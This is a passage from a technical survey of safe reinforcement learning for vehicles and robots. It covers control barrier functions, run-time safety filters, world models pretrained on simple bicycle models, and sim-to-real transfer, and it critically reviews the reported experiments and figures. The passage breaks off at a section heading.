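With an imperfect model, the policy can only satisfy the inequality for the predicted next state. Suppose the prediction understates the next value of $h$ by at most $\eta$. Then $h(s_{t+1})\le(1-\alpha)h(s_t)+\eta$, and applying this repeatedly gives

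$$h(s_k)\le(1-\alpha)^k h(s_0)+\frac{\eta}{\alpha}.$$

With $\eta$ at 1 cm and $\alpha=0.3$, a car that starts in a safe state can come at most 3.3 cm too close, however long it drives. The error doesn't build up because each check starts from the measured state. Requiring an extra margin of $\eta$ in every prediction prevents any intrusion. Without that margin, an $\alpha$ of 0.01 would allow an intrusion of up to 1 m, because the inequality then pushes the car back only weakly.

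The harder requirement is that a suitable action exists. If $h$ depends only on distance, $\alpha$ must account for how well the car can brake. With steps of 0.1 seconds, a car that approaches a wall at 100 km/h and can brake at 8 m/s² needs an $\alpha$ below about 0.03. A larger value lets the car reach states where no action satisfies the inequality.

There is also a problem of timing. When a driver brakes, the speed changes first and the distance one step later, so a constraint on the next distance does not restrict the braking at all. Ma, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Feasibility Enhancement of Constrained Receding Horizon Control Using Generalized Control Barrier Function*, solve this by skipping ahead to the first step that the action can influence. If that is step $m$, the condition becomes

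$$h(s_{t+m})\le(1-\alpha)^m\,h(s_t).$$

The proof by Ma and colleagues assumes that the model is exact and that the states in between are safe. It also requires a safe set in which the system can always stay, a condition they concede usually doesn't hold.

They tested the condition on a simulated car following another car, with a controller that plans 50 steps of 0.1 seconds ahead. Plain distance constraints on the next 10 steps led to violations. Constraints on all 50 steps prevented them, and so did a single barrier constraint on the second predicted step with $\alpha=0.01$, which took 14% to 23% less computing time. With 50 constraints, the one that limited the car was often around the 40th step, four seconds ahead. The controller assumes that the car in front keeps its present acceleration, which is reasonable for 0.2 seconds but not for four. A barrier can therefore give the controller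 some of the caution of a long rollout without relying on the distant predictions, if $\alpha$ suits the system.

### A barrier inside the training loop

The same group then used the condition in reinforcement learning. In *Model-based Constrained Reinforcement Learning using Generalized Control Barrier Function* (2021), Ma, Chen and colleagues trained a policy to cross a six-lane intersection without hitting other vehicles or the edge of the road. The paper shows clearly which tasks a prior model can take over and which still need the simulator.

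Their prior model has two parts. A dynamic bicycle model predicts the policy's own car. Each of up to eight surrounding vehicles keeps its current speed and either goes straight or turns on a fixed radius, 20 m for a right turn and 30 m for a left turn. Two circles cover each vehicle, one at the front and one at the rear, and $h$ measures how far the circles of two vehicles are from the minimum distance. Training then repeats these steps:

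1. The current policy drives in the SUMO traffic simulator, and the algorithm records the states.
2. From the recorded states, the algorithm runs the prior model three steps ahead and calculates by how much the policy exceeds the barrier limit. Because the model consists of equations, the algorithm can also calculate how a small change in each policy parameter would affect this excess.
3. The algorithm looks for the change in the parameters, $\Delta\theta$, that most reduces the driving penalty while meeting the barrier constraint.
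4. If no such change exists, a recovery step moves the policy towards meeting the constraint and ignores the driving penalty.

Step 3 replaces the real problem with a simpler one that is easy to solve:

$$\min_{\Delta\theta}\; g^\top\Delta\theta\quad\text{subject to}\quad z+C^\top\Delta\theta\le0,\qquad \tfrac12\,\Delta\theta^\top H\,\Delta\theta\le\delta.$$

Here $g$ is the gradient of the driving penalty, $z$ is the current excess over the barrier limit, and $C$ is the gradient of that excess. The last condition limits how much the policy's behaviour can change in one update. The rollout has three steps because steering and acceleration take that long to affect $h$ in this model. Ma and colleagues prove that with a shorter rollout $C$ would be zero, so no update could improve safety.

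They compared two versions of this method with two others. The first, constrained policy optimization, is a standard method that uses no model and learns what is dangerous by experiencing violations. The second uses the prior model but requires $h\le0$ at each of ten predicted steps. Each method had up to 2 million interactions with the simulator.

| Method | Average violation | Average return |
|---|---|---|
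| No model | 0.646 | −0.735 |
| 10-step model rollouts | 0.493 | −0.785 |
| Barrier, fixed $\alpha=0.3$ | 0.374 | −0.769 |
| Barrier, adaptive $\alpha$ | 0.169 | −1.052 |

The return adds up penalties for departing from the planned path or speed and for harsh steering and acceleration, so a perfect return is zero. Compared with the 10-step rollouts, the fixed barrier reduced violations by 24% and had a slightly better return. The adaptive barrier reduced violations by 74% compared with the method without a model, but its penalties were 43% larger. The two barrier methods reached the same levels of return as the 10-step method with 3.36 times fewer interactions.

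When predicted violations exceed a tolerance, the adaptive version *raises* $\alpha$, which loosens the constraint. The stated reason is that too strict a constraint often has no solution, so the algorithm spends its time on recovery steps. But the adaptive version also started at $\alpha=0.1$ instead of 0.3. This stricter start may explain some of its advantage, and the comparison can't separate that effect from the effect of adapting $\alpha$.

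The violation figures are sums of how far the squared distances between vehicles fell below the squared minimum, so one deep intrusion can count as much as many slight ones. We therefore can't tell from a figure of 0.169 how many runs ended in a collision.

Ma and colleagues also tried the policy on a real car, a Changan CS55 with an industrial computer on board. Test regulations restricted them to a two-lane intersection, and for safety a computer simulated the other vehicles and placed the real car among them. In nine cases, three each for turning left, going straight and turning right, the car avoided the virtual vehicles by braking, waiting, accelerating or steering around them. The trial exposed the policy to real steering and vehicle dynamics, but not to camera errors or human drivers. It demonstrated the policy's behaviour but did not measure a violation rate.

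All training took place in the SUMO traffic simulator, which generated the vehicles and made collisions harmless. SUMO also supplied the prior model with whether each vehicle was about to turn, which a car on a real road would have to predict. Ma and colleagues write that the policy learned without violating real-world constraints, which is true because the training involved no real vehicles. Violations still occurred during training, and they attribute these to approximations in the update. The prior model made the simulated training safer and faster but did not replace the simulator.

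### Filters that act at run time

The constraint in the intersection experiment applies to an average over many states, so it doesn't rule out single bad actions. A safety filter instead checks every action before the system carries it out. If the policy $\pi$ proposes an action that violates the barrier condition, the filter replaces it with the nearest action that satisfies it:

$$a_{\text{safe}}=\arg\min_a\|a-\pi(s)\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad h\big(\hat f(s,a)\big)\le(1-\alpha)\,h(s),$$

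where $\hat f(s,a)$ is the next state predicted by the model. This can protect the target system from the first action of training onwards, which no constraint on the policy's average behaviour can do.

The calculation has to finish within one control step. It is easiest if $h$ is linear and the dynamics are control-affine, meaning that the next state has the form $f(s)+g(s)a$. The allowed actions then form a half-space $w^\top a\ge b$, where $w$ and $b$ depend on the state. If a proposal $a$ falls outside, the filter adds $w\,(b-w^\top a)/\|w\|^2$ to it, which moves it to the nearest point on the boundary. If the motors have limits, the result must respect those too. The kinematic bicycle is not control-affine when the action is the steering angle, because the angle enters through a tangent, so an engineer has to choose a different input or an approximation.

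*CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) describes several disadvantages of run-time filters. The filter has to stay in place after training, since the policy may never learn to be safe without it. It can also block so many actions that the policy misses good solutions, and solving an optimisation problem at every step can be too slow for a humanoid robot. *CBF-RL* therefore uses a filter only during training and adds a reward that encourages the policy to propose actions that need no correction.

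Their filter treats the humanoid as a much simpler system, described by a few quantities such as the position of its centre of mass. As in the intersection experiment, the simple model supplied only the safety rule. The rest of the training relied on a simulator, in this case IsaacLab, with a full model of the robot and randomly varied physical parameters. A real Unitree G1 humanoid then avoided obstacles and climbed stairs without a filter. Yang and colleagues prove that a filter designed for continuous time keeps the simple model nearly safe in a simulation with short time steps, with an error that again has the form $\eta/\alpha$. The proof covers only the simple model with the filter on, so the only evidence for the real robot without a filter is experimental.

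A team that keeps the filter at run time needs a model that is accurate on the target system. *Safe Deep Policy Adaptation* (SafeDPA; Xiao, He and colleagues, 2023) trained such a model in simulation and corrected it with a little real data. The target system was a one-tenth-scale remote-controlled car that had to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle. The lightweight simulator combined a kinematic bicycle model, a standard speed and steering controller, and a random drag force. It produced 20 million examples for training a neural network that predicts the car's motion. A second network estimates the kind of drag on the car from its recent motion.

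The real data amounted to 0.1% of the simulated data, or about 20,000 examples. This would be about 17 minutes of driving at the car's control rate of 20 steps per second. The car collected this data by driving in circles on clear ground with nothing attached, so there was nothing to hit. The fine-tuned model was about ten times more accurate on a set of real trajectories.

Xiao and colleagues then tested the car alone and with loads that it had never pulled in simulation or fine-tuning. They compared SafeDPA, with and without fine-tuning, with an adaptive policy that had no filter and had only learned to avoid a penalty for collisions. The safety rates were as follows, where 1 means that no unsafe event occurred:

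| Load | Filter, fine-tuned | Filter, not fine-tuned | No filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Cardboard box | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Chair | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.25 |

Without fine-tuning, the filter added fairly little safety for the car with no load, so a filter built on a poor model can make a system seem safer than it is. Fine-tuning raised the safety rate in all three cases. But the fine-tuned filter did worst with no load, even though its real data came from that case. A load slows the car down, which may have made the other two cases easier.

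The theorem behind SafeDPA guarantees that the car stays safe if the filter uses a large enough margin and always finds an allowed action. The margin required depends on upper bounds on the errors in $f$ and $g$, the two parts of the dynamics model, and in the drag estimate. These bounds must hold in every state. Xiao and colleagues suggest estimating the margin from the fine-tuning data, and note that exact bounds are difficult to obtain. Data from an unloaded car on clear ground can't establish a bound for a car pulling a chair, so the theorem doesn't cover the most impressive result in the table.

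### Learning the filter's model without a simulator

Two methods from 2026 learn the filter's model from recordings of the target system, without a separate simulator. In both papers, the target system was a simulation that stood in for a real one.

*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Dyna-SAuR; Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) also learns the filter itself. The user only has to specify which states count as failures, such as a robot having fallen, and doesn't have to write a barrier function that accounts for the system's limits, which is difficult. The filter must also keep the system out of states from which failure is unavoidable, and Dyna-SAuR finds these by simulating many possible futures in the learned model.

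The model is an ensemble of seven neural networks trained on the same recordings. Their predictions tend to differ more where there is less data, so Dyna-SAuR calculates a prediction's uncertainty from how much they differ. State-action pairs with an uncertainty below a threshold form the "certain" region.

The filter trains entirely inside this model. For each state, it outputs a half-space of allowed actions. It receives a reward of 1 for each step that is safe and stays in the region where the model is certain. Failing or leaving that region ends the run with a penalty of 100. A small penalty also discourages the filter from forbidding more actions than necessary. Many training runs begin shortly before a point where an earlier run failed, so the filter trains on situations where it can still prevent a failure.

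Next, the control policy trains with the filter in place, both in the model and on the target system. The networks learn from the new data collected on the target system, which expands the certain region. A new filter and a new policy then train from scratch, and the new filter can allow more actions. This cycle repeats every 40,000 interactions.

Eisele and colleagues compared Dyna-SAuR with three other methods on two tasks, over ten runs each. In CartPole, a cart has to move to a position near the end of its track while balancing a pole, and it fails if the pole tips more than 24° or the cart leaves the track. In Walker, a two-legged robot with six motors must not fall or jump too high. Dyna-SAuR had at least a hundred times fewer failures during training than any other method in both tasks, and none of its CartPole runs had more than one failure. Among the methods with safety mechanisms,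 it had the highest return on CartPole and matched the best on Walker. The method without any safety mechanism had a higher return in both tasks.

The count leaves out the initial data. Dyna-SAuR began with 30,000 recorded interactions for CartPole and 4 million for Walker, a hundred times as many as in one of its training cycles. Eisele and colleagues gathered these without safety constraints, using a simple controller for CartPole and a half-trained policy for Walker. The comparison between methods is fair in this respect, because the other methods either received the same data or had an equally long warm-up that was also left out of the count. But on a real robot, a fall during the warm-up does as much damage as a later one. Eisele and colleagues point out that the data could also come from existing records.

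Walker needs so much data because the model has to be accurate for every combination of the six motor commands in a half-space, not just for those a sensible controller would choose. The return on Walker also hardly improved during training, which Eisele and colleagues take as a sign that the certain region expands too slowly in complex systems.

Dyna-SAuR aims to avoid failure with high probability over a limited number of steps, but its learned filter has not been proven safe. The filter's safety in the model carries over to the target system only if the model is accurate throughout the certain region. Eisele and colleagues checked this for the first five models of one CartPole run by comparing predictions with the true next states on two grids of 6,561 states, with 32 actions in each state. Every prediction in the certain region had an error below 0.01, and the model was also accurate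 in a much larger area, which is good evidence that the threshold was cautious. However, the check covered only single steps on two slices of a four-dimensional space. They did not run this check for Walker, where foot contacts would make it more important.

*CAPSULE* (Narava, Verma and colleagues, 2026) keeps a hand-written barrier function $h$ and learns only the dynamics. Its model also uses an ensemble, which trains on one million recorded transitions before the policy starts to learn and then stays fixed. Each network predicts a control-affine change of state plus Gaussian noise whose size depends on the state. The filter shifts the predicted state by a multiple of the noise and applies the barrier condition to the shifted state, so it allows uncertain regions but requires a larger margin where the predictions are noisier. If no action meets the condition, the filter relaxes it by $\epsilon$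 at a heavy penalty. As long as the predictions hold and $\epsilon$ stays below a fixed limit, $h$ can't exceed that limit divided by $\alpha$.

This margin is incomplete because it uses the average noise that the networks predict and leaves out how much their predictions differ. In a region without data, the networks may all predict little noise but very different next states, so the margin would stay small where the model is least reliable. The formula also subtracts the margin from the predicted state, which is cautious if low values are dangerous, as when a distance must not become too small. For a speed limit, the margin would have to be added.

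Narava and colleagues tested CAPSULE and other methods under speed limits on three simulated robots, Hopper, Walker and HalfCheetah. They plot the violations as curves averaged over five runs. CAPSULE had the fewest violations on Hopper and far fewer than the other methods on Walker. On HalfCheetah all methods had many violations, but CAPSULE had fewer than the others. The method with the most violations on Hopper and Walker also earned the highest rewards there, because it ignored the limit.

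These results are less informative about safe learning than Dyna-SAuR's. The violations come from test episodes after each update, not from training steps. A speed limit is also easy for a barrier to enforce, because a motor changes the speed within one step, while avoiding a fall or a collision requires acting several steps ahead.

CAPSULE's guarantee holds if the noise is normally distributed with the predicted size, the average prediction is right, and an allowed action exists. Even then, it holds at each step only with a certain probability. If the next state has a 0.1% chance of falling outside the expected range at each step, it has a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 1,000 independent steps.

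Both methods replace the simulator with recordings, so the contents of those recordings matter most. A company that operates cars or robots may have millions of steps recorded during normal use, at no extra risk. But these recordings contain few of the actions a filter has to judge. To cover them, Eisele and colleagues replaced every second action of their controller with a random one, which would be too dangerous with a car in traffic.

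## Pretraining on a simple model and correcting it with real data

A simple vehicle model can generate, without risk, millions of the driving mistakes that are rare in ordinary recordings, although it will simulate each one slightly inaccurately. Some methods therefore train on simulated data first and then correct the result with a small amount of data from the target system. They usually train a world model, a learned model that predicts future states and rewards.

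Remonda and colleagues developed Prior-Informed Adaptation (PIA), a method of this kind for race cars, and varied how much of the simulated data came from a simple model. They tested it on unfamiliar tracks in the racing simulator Assetto Corsa and then on a full-size car.

### How Prior-Informed Adaptation works

The simple model is a dynamic bicycle model with tyre forces, aerodynamic loads and a drivetrain. Assetto Corsa is the high-fidelity simulator, with more realistic vehicle dynamics and laser-scanned tracks. The method has five steps:

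1. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm, soft actor-critic, learns to drive in each simulator, and the team keeps the driving data. Assetto Corsa supplied 6 million steps from each of six tracks.
2. Every recording gets a label for its source (bicycle model, Assetto Corsa or real car) and its track. The label is an input to the networks, so they can learn that the same steering command has different effects in different sources.
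3. The world model trains on this stored data.
4. The car drives one episode on the target system. A planner uses the world model to compare many short action sequences and choose what to do.
5. The world model trains on a mixture of stored and new data. Steps 4 and 5 then repeat.

The share of stored data in the mixture starts at 1 and falls in equal steps to 0.5 by the last episode, which is 0.01 per episode over 50 episodes. If the method drew from all data equally, a few minutes of new driving would have little effect alongside dozens of hours of simulation. Keeping the stored share at or above half keeps the model training on situations that the new data don't cover.

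The planner has to choose actions while the world model still contains the simulators' errors. It scores a sequence of $H$ actions by

$$G=\sum_{h=0}^{H-1}\gamma^h\big(\hat r_h-\lambda u_h\big)+\gamma^H\big(\bar Q_H-\lambda u_H\big).$$

Here $\hat r_h$ is the predicted reward at step $h$. Several value networks each estimate the total future reward. $\bar Q_H$ is the average of their estimates at the end of the sequence, $u_h$ is the standard deviation of their estimates at step $h$, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty for disagreement.

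Suppose half the networks estimate a value of 40 for a risky line through a corner and the other half estimate 70, while all of them estimate 50 for a cautious line. The risky line has the higher average, 55, but its standard deviation is 15. If we ignore discounting and everything before the last step, then with $\lambda=0.5$ the risky line scores $55 - 0.5 \times 15 = 47.5$. The cautious line scores 50, so the planner takes it. Penalizing uncertain predictions in this way is a form of pessimism.

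Disagreement between the networks is a good warning only where data are scarce. Where the bicycle model has supplied millions of steps, the networks may all agree on the same wrong value. The source labels probably reduce this problem, because few steps are labelled as coming from the target system. PIA also maximises reward without a cost limit, and the results measure safety only by how often the car left the track or stalled.

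### How much high-fidelity data the bicycle model replaced

The main experiment on data mixtures used the Silverstone circuit in Assetto Corsa as the target system. The Assetto Corsa data for pretraining came from other tracks. The bicycle model, by contrast, could drive on a copy of Silverstone's layout, because a racing team normally knows the layout in advance. The results were as follows:

| Pretraining data | Failures | Miles per failure | First successful episode | Best lap |
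|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 0.03 | none | none |
| 39M bicycle steps | 46 | 3.98 | 36 | 115.90 s |
| 36M Assetto Corsa steps | 18 | 34.62 | 8 | 114.16 s |
| 39M bicycle + 1M Assetto Corsa | 19 | 33.46 | 6 | 112.90 s |
| 3M bicycle + 36M Assetto Corsa | 11 | 68.80 | 5 | 112.17 s |

A failure ends the episode, so a poor policy also covers less distance, which is why miles per failure vary much more than the number of failures. A lap of Silverstone is about 3.7 miles, so after pretraining on the bicycle model alone, the car failed about once per lap. That is far better than starting without pretraining, but it would be unacceptable on a real car.

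Adding 1 million high-fidelity steps to the bicycle data made the car about as safe as training on 36 million high-fidelity steps did, and more than a second faster per lap. In this experiment, the bicycle model replaced 97% of the high-fidelity data with almost no loss of safety. It seems that a simple model can supply most of the training data and that a little accurate data is enough to correct it.

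A real project may not be able to cut its high-fidelity simulation by 97%, for two reasons. First, the bicycle data included the layout of Silverstone, and the 36 million Assetto Corsa steps did not. The near tie therefore compares a crude model of the test track with an accurate model of other tracks. A run with only 1 million Assetto Corsa steps, or with bicycle data from other tracks, would help separate the effect of knowing the track from the effect of model accuracy.

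The other reason is that Assetto Corsa was both the high-fidelity simulator and the target system. The "high-fidelity" data therefore had exactly the right vehicle dynamics, which no simulator has for a real car. For a real car, the closest equivalent of the 1 million steps would be a lot of driving with that car on other tracks. Such data can be dangerous to collect. When soft actor-critic was learning to drive Silverstone from scratch, it failed every 0.28 miles.

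A smaller test, which used Assetto Corsa data from just one other track, partly fills the gap. With those data alone, PIA drove 5.20 miles per failure at Silverstone. Adding data from the bicycle model at Silverstone raised this to 11.26. Remonda and colleagues also tried domain randomisation, which here meant varying the simulator's tyre grip, mass, engine torque and rotational inertia during data generation. Adding randomised bicycle data instead gave 13.31, while the randomised data alone gave only 3.43. The combination again beat either source alone, but remained far below 33.46. The near tie in the main experiment may therefore depend on details such as which tracks the high-fidelity data cover.

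The last row is the most useful for a team that already has a good simulator. Adding 3 million bicycle-model steps to the 36 million high-fidelity steps reduced failures from 18 to 11 and doubled the miles per failure. All these figures come from three training runs per method, so small differences, such as 18 versus 19 failures, mean little.

### What the bicycle data contributed

To find out why the bicycle data helped, Remonda and colleagues hid some of the measurements in them. They kept either the geometry (such as the track borders and the curvature ahead) or the signals about the car's own motion:

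| Bicycle data | Failures | Miles per failure | Best lap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 34.62 | 114.16 s |
| Geometry only | 14 | 49.72 | 113.39 s |
| Motion only | 27 | 17.46 | 114.43 s |
| Both | 11 | 68.80 | 112.17 s |

Geometry alone gave almost half of the improvement in miles per failure, while motion signals alone made the car less safe than using no bicycle-model data. Much of the benefit therefore came from practice on the track rather than from the model's equations for the car. The comparison doesn't fully separate the two, however, because the distance to the track border changes as the car moves, so even the "geometry only" data partly reflect the bicycle model's dynamics. Motion signals without any view of the track are also a poor basis for learning which states are dangerous.

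Removing the labels raised failures from 11 to 29, which was more than with no bicycle data. Mixing data from two simulators can therefore do harm if the networks cannot distinguish between them.

Removing the penalty for disagreement raised failures from 9 to 20 and cut the miles per failure from 37.62 to 8.32. The full method reached 68.80 miles per failure in the other comparisons, so the setup here must have differed in some way, but the penalty still had a large effect within this pair of runs.

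PIA was not the safest method everywhere. On the Red Bull Ring, its main competitor, FOWM, drove 39.14 miles per failure, compared with 34.48 for PIA with bicycle data and 26.40 without. FOWM is an earlier method that also pretrains a world model and penalises disagreement between value networks. PIA was faster on that track, with a best lap of 84.34 seconds against 87.83, so it may have traded some safety for speed.

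Across all five tests, PIA with bicycle data averaged 281.73 miles per failure and FOWM averaged 164.38. The easy Indianapolis track dominates these averages, with over 1,200 miles per failure for PIA. Excluding Indianapolis, PIA with bicycle data averaged 43.9 and FOWM averaged 26.8. Part of this gap is because FOWM had no bicycle data and so had never seen the layouts of the test tracks. When PIA also had no bicycle data, it averaged 30.0 on the same four tests, close to FOWM.

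Two of the five tests changed the track's grip at Silverstone but left the bicycle model's grip unchanged. PIA with bicycle data fell from 68.80 miles per failure to 46.57 on a surface with varying grip and 25.57 on a slippery one. It still did better than the other methods on both surfaces, so a prior model with the wrong friction was still useful.

### Forty-four minutes on a real race car

Remonda and colleagues then tested the method on a full-size race car on an oval track. They first recorded 11 minutes of the car performing set manoeuvres, such as full-throttle acceleration and circles at different speeds. They then ran four sessions of eight episodes. Each session started with a world model pretrained on data from the bicycle model, Assetto Corsa and all the real driving so far, and the model kept learning during the session.

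| Real data before the session | Share of pretraining data | Successful episodes | First success | Best valid time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 min | 0.28% | 3 of 8 | episode 5 | none |
| 18 min | 0.46% | 5 of 8 | episode 2 | 51.43 s |
| 39 min | 1.02% | 6 of 8 | episode 1 | 50.18 s |
| 44 min | 1.13% | 8 of 8 | episode 1 | 49.55 s |

A time was valid only if the car finished and never went more than a metre out of bounds. In the first session, three episodes counted as successes although none produced a valid time, so the standard for success must have been looser. The largest excursion averaged 1.53 m in that session and about 0.3 m in the others.

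The team also tried the method on real data alone, but the car drove so erratically that they stopped the run for safety. This failure is the strongest evidence in the paper that an imprecise prior model makes real-world learning safer. However, every successful session used both the bicycle model and Assetto Corsa, so the trial doesn't show that the bicycle model alone would have been enough.

Ten of the 32 episodes failed. By the definitions at the start of the report, the method came close to a safe policy at the end but did not achieve safety during learning. The final result is also uncertain, because eight successes in a row are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 31% (at 95% confidence).

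A conventional controller, which plans with a carefully engineered vehicle model, succeeded in every episode without any learning. Its best time was 52.47 seconds, so PIA ended up about 6% faster. A team that already has such a controller would gain that speed by switching to PIA, but would have to accept failed episodes while it learns.

The trial covered one track and one surface, with no other cars. The average speed in the last session was about 55 km/h. Remonda and colleagues add that the method needs simulated and real data in the same format. That is easy for speeds and positions but harder for camera images.

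### Correcting only the dynamics

PIA retrains the whole world model on the new data. Levy, Westenbroek and colleagues (2026) argue in *Simulation Distillation* for retraining only part of it. Their method, SimDist, also pretrains a world model in simulation, but on the real robot it updates only the network that predicts the effects of actions. It freezes the networks that interpret the sensors and estimate reward and value.

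The argument is that most of the simulator's errors concern the effects of actions. A value estimate only has to rank states correctly. In both simulation and reality, a peg just above its hole is closer to success than one lying on the table, even if the simulated friction is wrong. The network can learn the real effects of actions by predicting what will happen when the robot moves and learning from the difference between the prediction and the result. Learning values from real data is harder, because a reward may come long after the action that led to it.

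The SimDist experiments used a robot arm that inserted a peg and screwed on a table leg, and a four-legged robot that crossed foam and a slippery slope. With 15 to 30 minutes of real data, SimDist typically scored about twice as high as any rival method. The slope had Teflon panels, and the robot's feet were wrapped in plastic. There, the pretrained model predicted that the foot would hold when it actually slid. After the update, the model predicted the slide, and its average prediction error on a new run fell from 0.076 to 0.019.

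Performance collapsed when Levy and colleagues also let the sensor network change, because the frozen value network then received inputs it had not been trained on. Updating the value network made the robot lose what it had learned in simulation.

Levy and colleagues found in simulation that the pretraining data had to be large and varied. The arm inserted the peg in 90% of trials with all the data, 72% with half and 6% with a tenth. When the same amount of data came only from a skilled policy, without deliberate mistakes, the arm succeeded in 10% of trials. A planner considers many actions that a skilled policy would never take, so the training data has to include the results of those actions. The four-legged robot was less sensitive to the amount of data, and lost only 15% of its reward with a tenth of it.

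Remonda and colleagues made up for using less high-fidelity data by adding 39 million steps from the bicycle model, while Levy and colleagues added nothing in its place. This may explain why Levy and colleagues' results seem to contradict the near tie at Silverstone, where training with 1 million high-fidelity steps nearly matched training with 36 million. High-fidelity data may be replaceable only if another source supplies the variety.

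SimDist's frozen value network is a safety weakness. The four-legged robot plans half a second ahead (25 steps at 50 steps per second). The corrected dynamics can predict a slip within that time, but beyond it the planner relies on values from a simulator in which the feet had more grip. It may therefore rate a state highly even though a fall will follow a second later. Levy and colleagues note that frozen values can limit performance when they no longer separate good real trajectories from mediocre ones. Their experiments measured success and distance covered, and set no limit on falls.

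An earlier method keeps the simulator's values in a different way. *Rapidly Adapting Policies to the Real World via Simulation-Guided Fine-Tuning* (2025) has no learned dynamics in its basic form. It changes the reward for moving from state $s$ to $s'$ to

$$\bar r(s,s')=r(s)+\gamma V_{\text{sim}}(s')-V_{\text{sim}}(s),$$

where $V_{\text{sim}}$ is the value estimate from simulation. The policy then learns from short stretches of real experience. If one adds up this reward over a stretch, with discounting, the values in between cancel. What remains is the real reward, plus the discounted simulated value of the last state, minus that of the first. The simulator thus shows which states to aim for, and real data show how to get there. Levy and colleagues included a version of this method in their tests of the robot arm. It did not collapse during real training, as some others did, but it improved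 more slowly than SimDist, which can also evaluate actions that the robot has never tried.

### A kinematic bicycle as a statistical prior

PIA and SimDist both need a large set of simulated data before they start. Treven, Sukhija and colleagues (2025), in *Simulation Priors for Data-Efficient Deep Learning*, use a simple model more directly, as a prior in the statistical sense. Their method, SIMPEL, treats the unknown dynamics as

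$$h(x)=g(x,\phi)+\tilde h(x),$$

where $x$ is the present state and action and $g$ is the simple model. Its parameters $\phi$, such as mass and length, are uncertain within a plausible range. The term $\tilde h$ stands for everything the simple model leaves out. SIMPEL describes it by a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions with two main settings: how large the function typically is, and how quickly it varies with $x$.

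SIMPEL trains a group of neural networks. At randomly chosen states and actions, it draws many possible values of $h$ from the formula and computes their mean and spread. It then trains the networks to fit both these values and the real measurements. The networks behave like the simple model when there is little real data, but follow the measurements as more data are added. The spread of their predictions shows how uncertain they are.

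Treven and colleagues tested SIMPEL on a small remote-controlled car that had to turn 180° and park about 2 m away, a manoeuvre that involves drifting. The prior was a kinematic bicycle model, which can't represent drifting. The car also took about 80 milliseconds to respond to a command, so they added the last three commands to the state.

*Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap with Bayesian Inference* (Rothfuss, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) describes the same experiment for an earlier version of the method. It ran for 20 episodes of 100 steps at 30 steps per second, or about 67 seconds of driving. With the bicycle prior, the car drove close to the target in the first episode and parked almost perfectly by the tenth. Without the prior, it didn't move in the first episode and drove away from the target in the tenth. The prior roughly halved the number of episodes needed.

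The bicycle model was therefore still useful even though it gets the most difficult part of the manoeuvre wrong, because it correctly predicts the rest, such as the throttle speeding the car up and the steering turning it. But it worked only as a starting point. When Treven and colleagues just fitted the model's parameters to the data, the policy was worse, because no choice of parameters lets a kinematic bicycle model drift.

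They also replaced the kinematic bicycle model with one that includes tyre forces. In simulation, both versions earned high rewards with small and large data sets. On this task, a more detailed prior apparently added little once real data could correct the simple one.

The two settings of the Gaussian process matter for safety. An engineer who expects only a small gap between the bicycle model and the real car will set the typical size of $\tilde h$ low. If the gap is actually large, the networks will make wrong predictions with low uncertainty wherever there are no data yet, and a pessimistic planner or safety filter that relies on that uncertainty will allow too much risk. The experiments don't test this. They measured prediction quality and reward, and the small car does little damage when it misses its parking place.

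### When the simulator is too wrong to transfer a policy

SimDist and Simulation-Guided Fine-Tuning both rely on the simulator's value estimates to identify which states are worth reaching. In *Overcoming the Sim-to-Real Gap*, Wagenmaker, Huang and colleagues (2024) rely less on the simulator, using it only to learn how to explore. They argue that collecting informative data doesn't require the precise movements that solving a task may require.

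An example from their paper, a kind of combination lock, shows how this works. There are two actions at each of $H$ steps, and only one sequence leads to the state where the simulator and the real system differ. With $H=20$, random actions reach that state about once in 524,000 attempts. The policy that is best in the simulator never goes there, so running it on the real system doesn't reveal the error. But the simulator is accurate up to that point, so a policy trained to reach the state in simulation also reaches it in reality, and a few visits are enough to discover the error.

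Wagenmaker and colleagues prove a general version. It assumes that the total variation distance between the simulated and real next states is at most $\epsilon_{\text{sim}}$ everywhere, as in the simulation lemma. The exploration policies work if

$$\epsilon_{\text{sim}}\le\frac{\lambda^*}{64\,dHA^3},$$

where $A$ is the number of actions, $d$ is the number of features that describe the dynamics, and $\lambda^*$ measures how easily policies can reach all kinds of situations in the simulator. The condition doesn't contain the accuracy that the final policy should have. A simulator that is good enough for exploration can therefore lead to a policy of any desired quality, if there is enough real data. Transferring the simulator's best policy offers no such guarantee, because its loss may stay in proportion to $\epsilon_{\text{sim}}$.

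The theorem is more useful for explanation than for planning an experiment. The number of real episodes it requires grows with $H^{16}$, which is $10^{16}$ for ten steps. Like the simulation lemma, it gives no useful guarantee for a deterministic bicycle model.

The experiment is more encouraging. A robot arm had to push a puck from the centre of a table to the edge. In simulation, Wagenmaker and colleagues trained 15 exploration policies for 20 million steps. Each earned reward for the task and for behaving differently from the others, so they stayed near the puck but pushed it in different ways. These policies then collected data on the real robot, and a new policy learned the task from that data.

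This approach succeeded in 6 of 6 trials. The standard approach, which takes the policy that solves the task in simulation and keeps training it on the real robot, succeeded in 0 of 6. Both used the same simulator, with randomly varied table friction, so the difference came from what they transferred. This difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the comparison covers only one task.

In two tests between simulators, transferring exploration policies also worked better than transferring the task policy. In the first, a robot had to touch a hanging ball with a chopstick and received a reward only on contact. The transferred task policy never touched the ball and so produced no reward to learn from, while the exploration policies hit it occasionally, which was enough for the robot to learn. In the second, a robot had to hammer in a nail whose position and stiffness lay outside the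 range of the simulated training. The task policy improved, but more slowly than with the exploration policies and with a lower final success rate.

This approach can be unsafe during training because it deliberately sends the target system into varied situations, and the theorem also requires random actions. The method has no safeguards to limit harm, which is acceptable for a puck on a table but not for a car. A car would need at least a safety filter during exploration.

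## Experiments that raise or lower simulator fidelity

The racing experiments above mixed crude and accurate simulation in the training data. To test more directly how much fidelity a policy needs, researchers have trained policies in simulators that differ in one respect and run them on the same target system. They have done this for walking robots, robot soccer players, a simulated car, a pair of robot arms and a robot that holds an ultrasound probe. The results look contradictory, because the simpler simulator produced the better policy in one case and a much worse one in others.

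### A simple simulator that beat a detailed one

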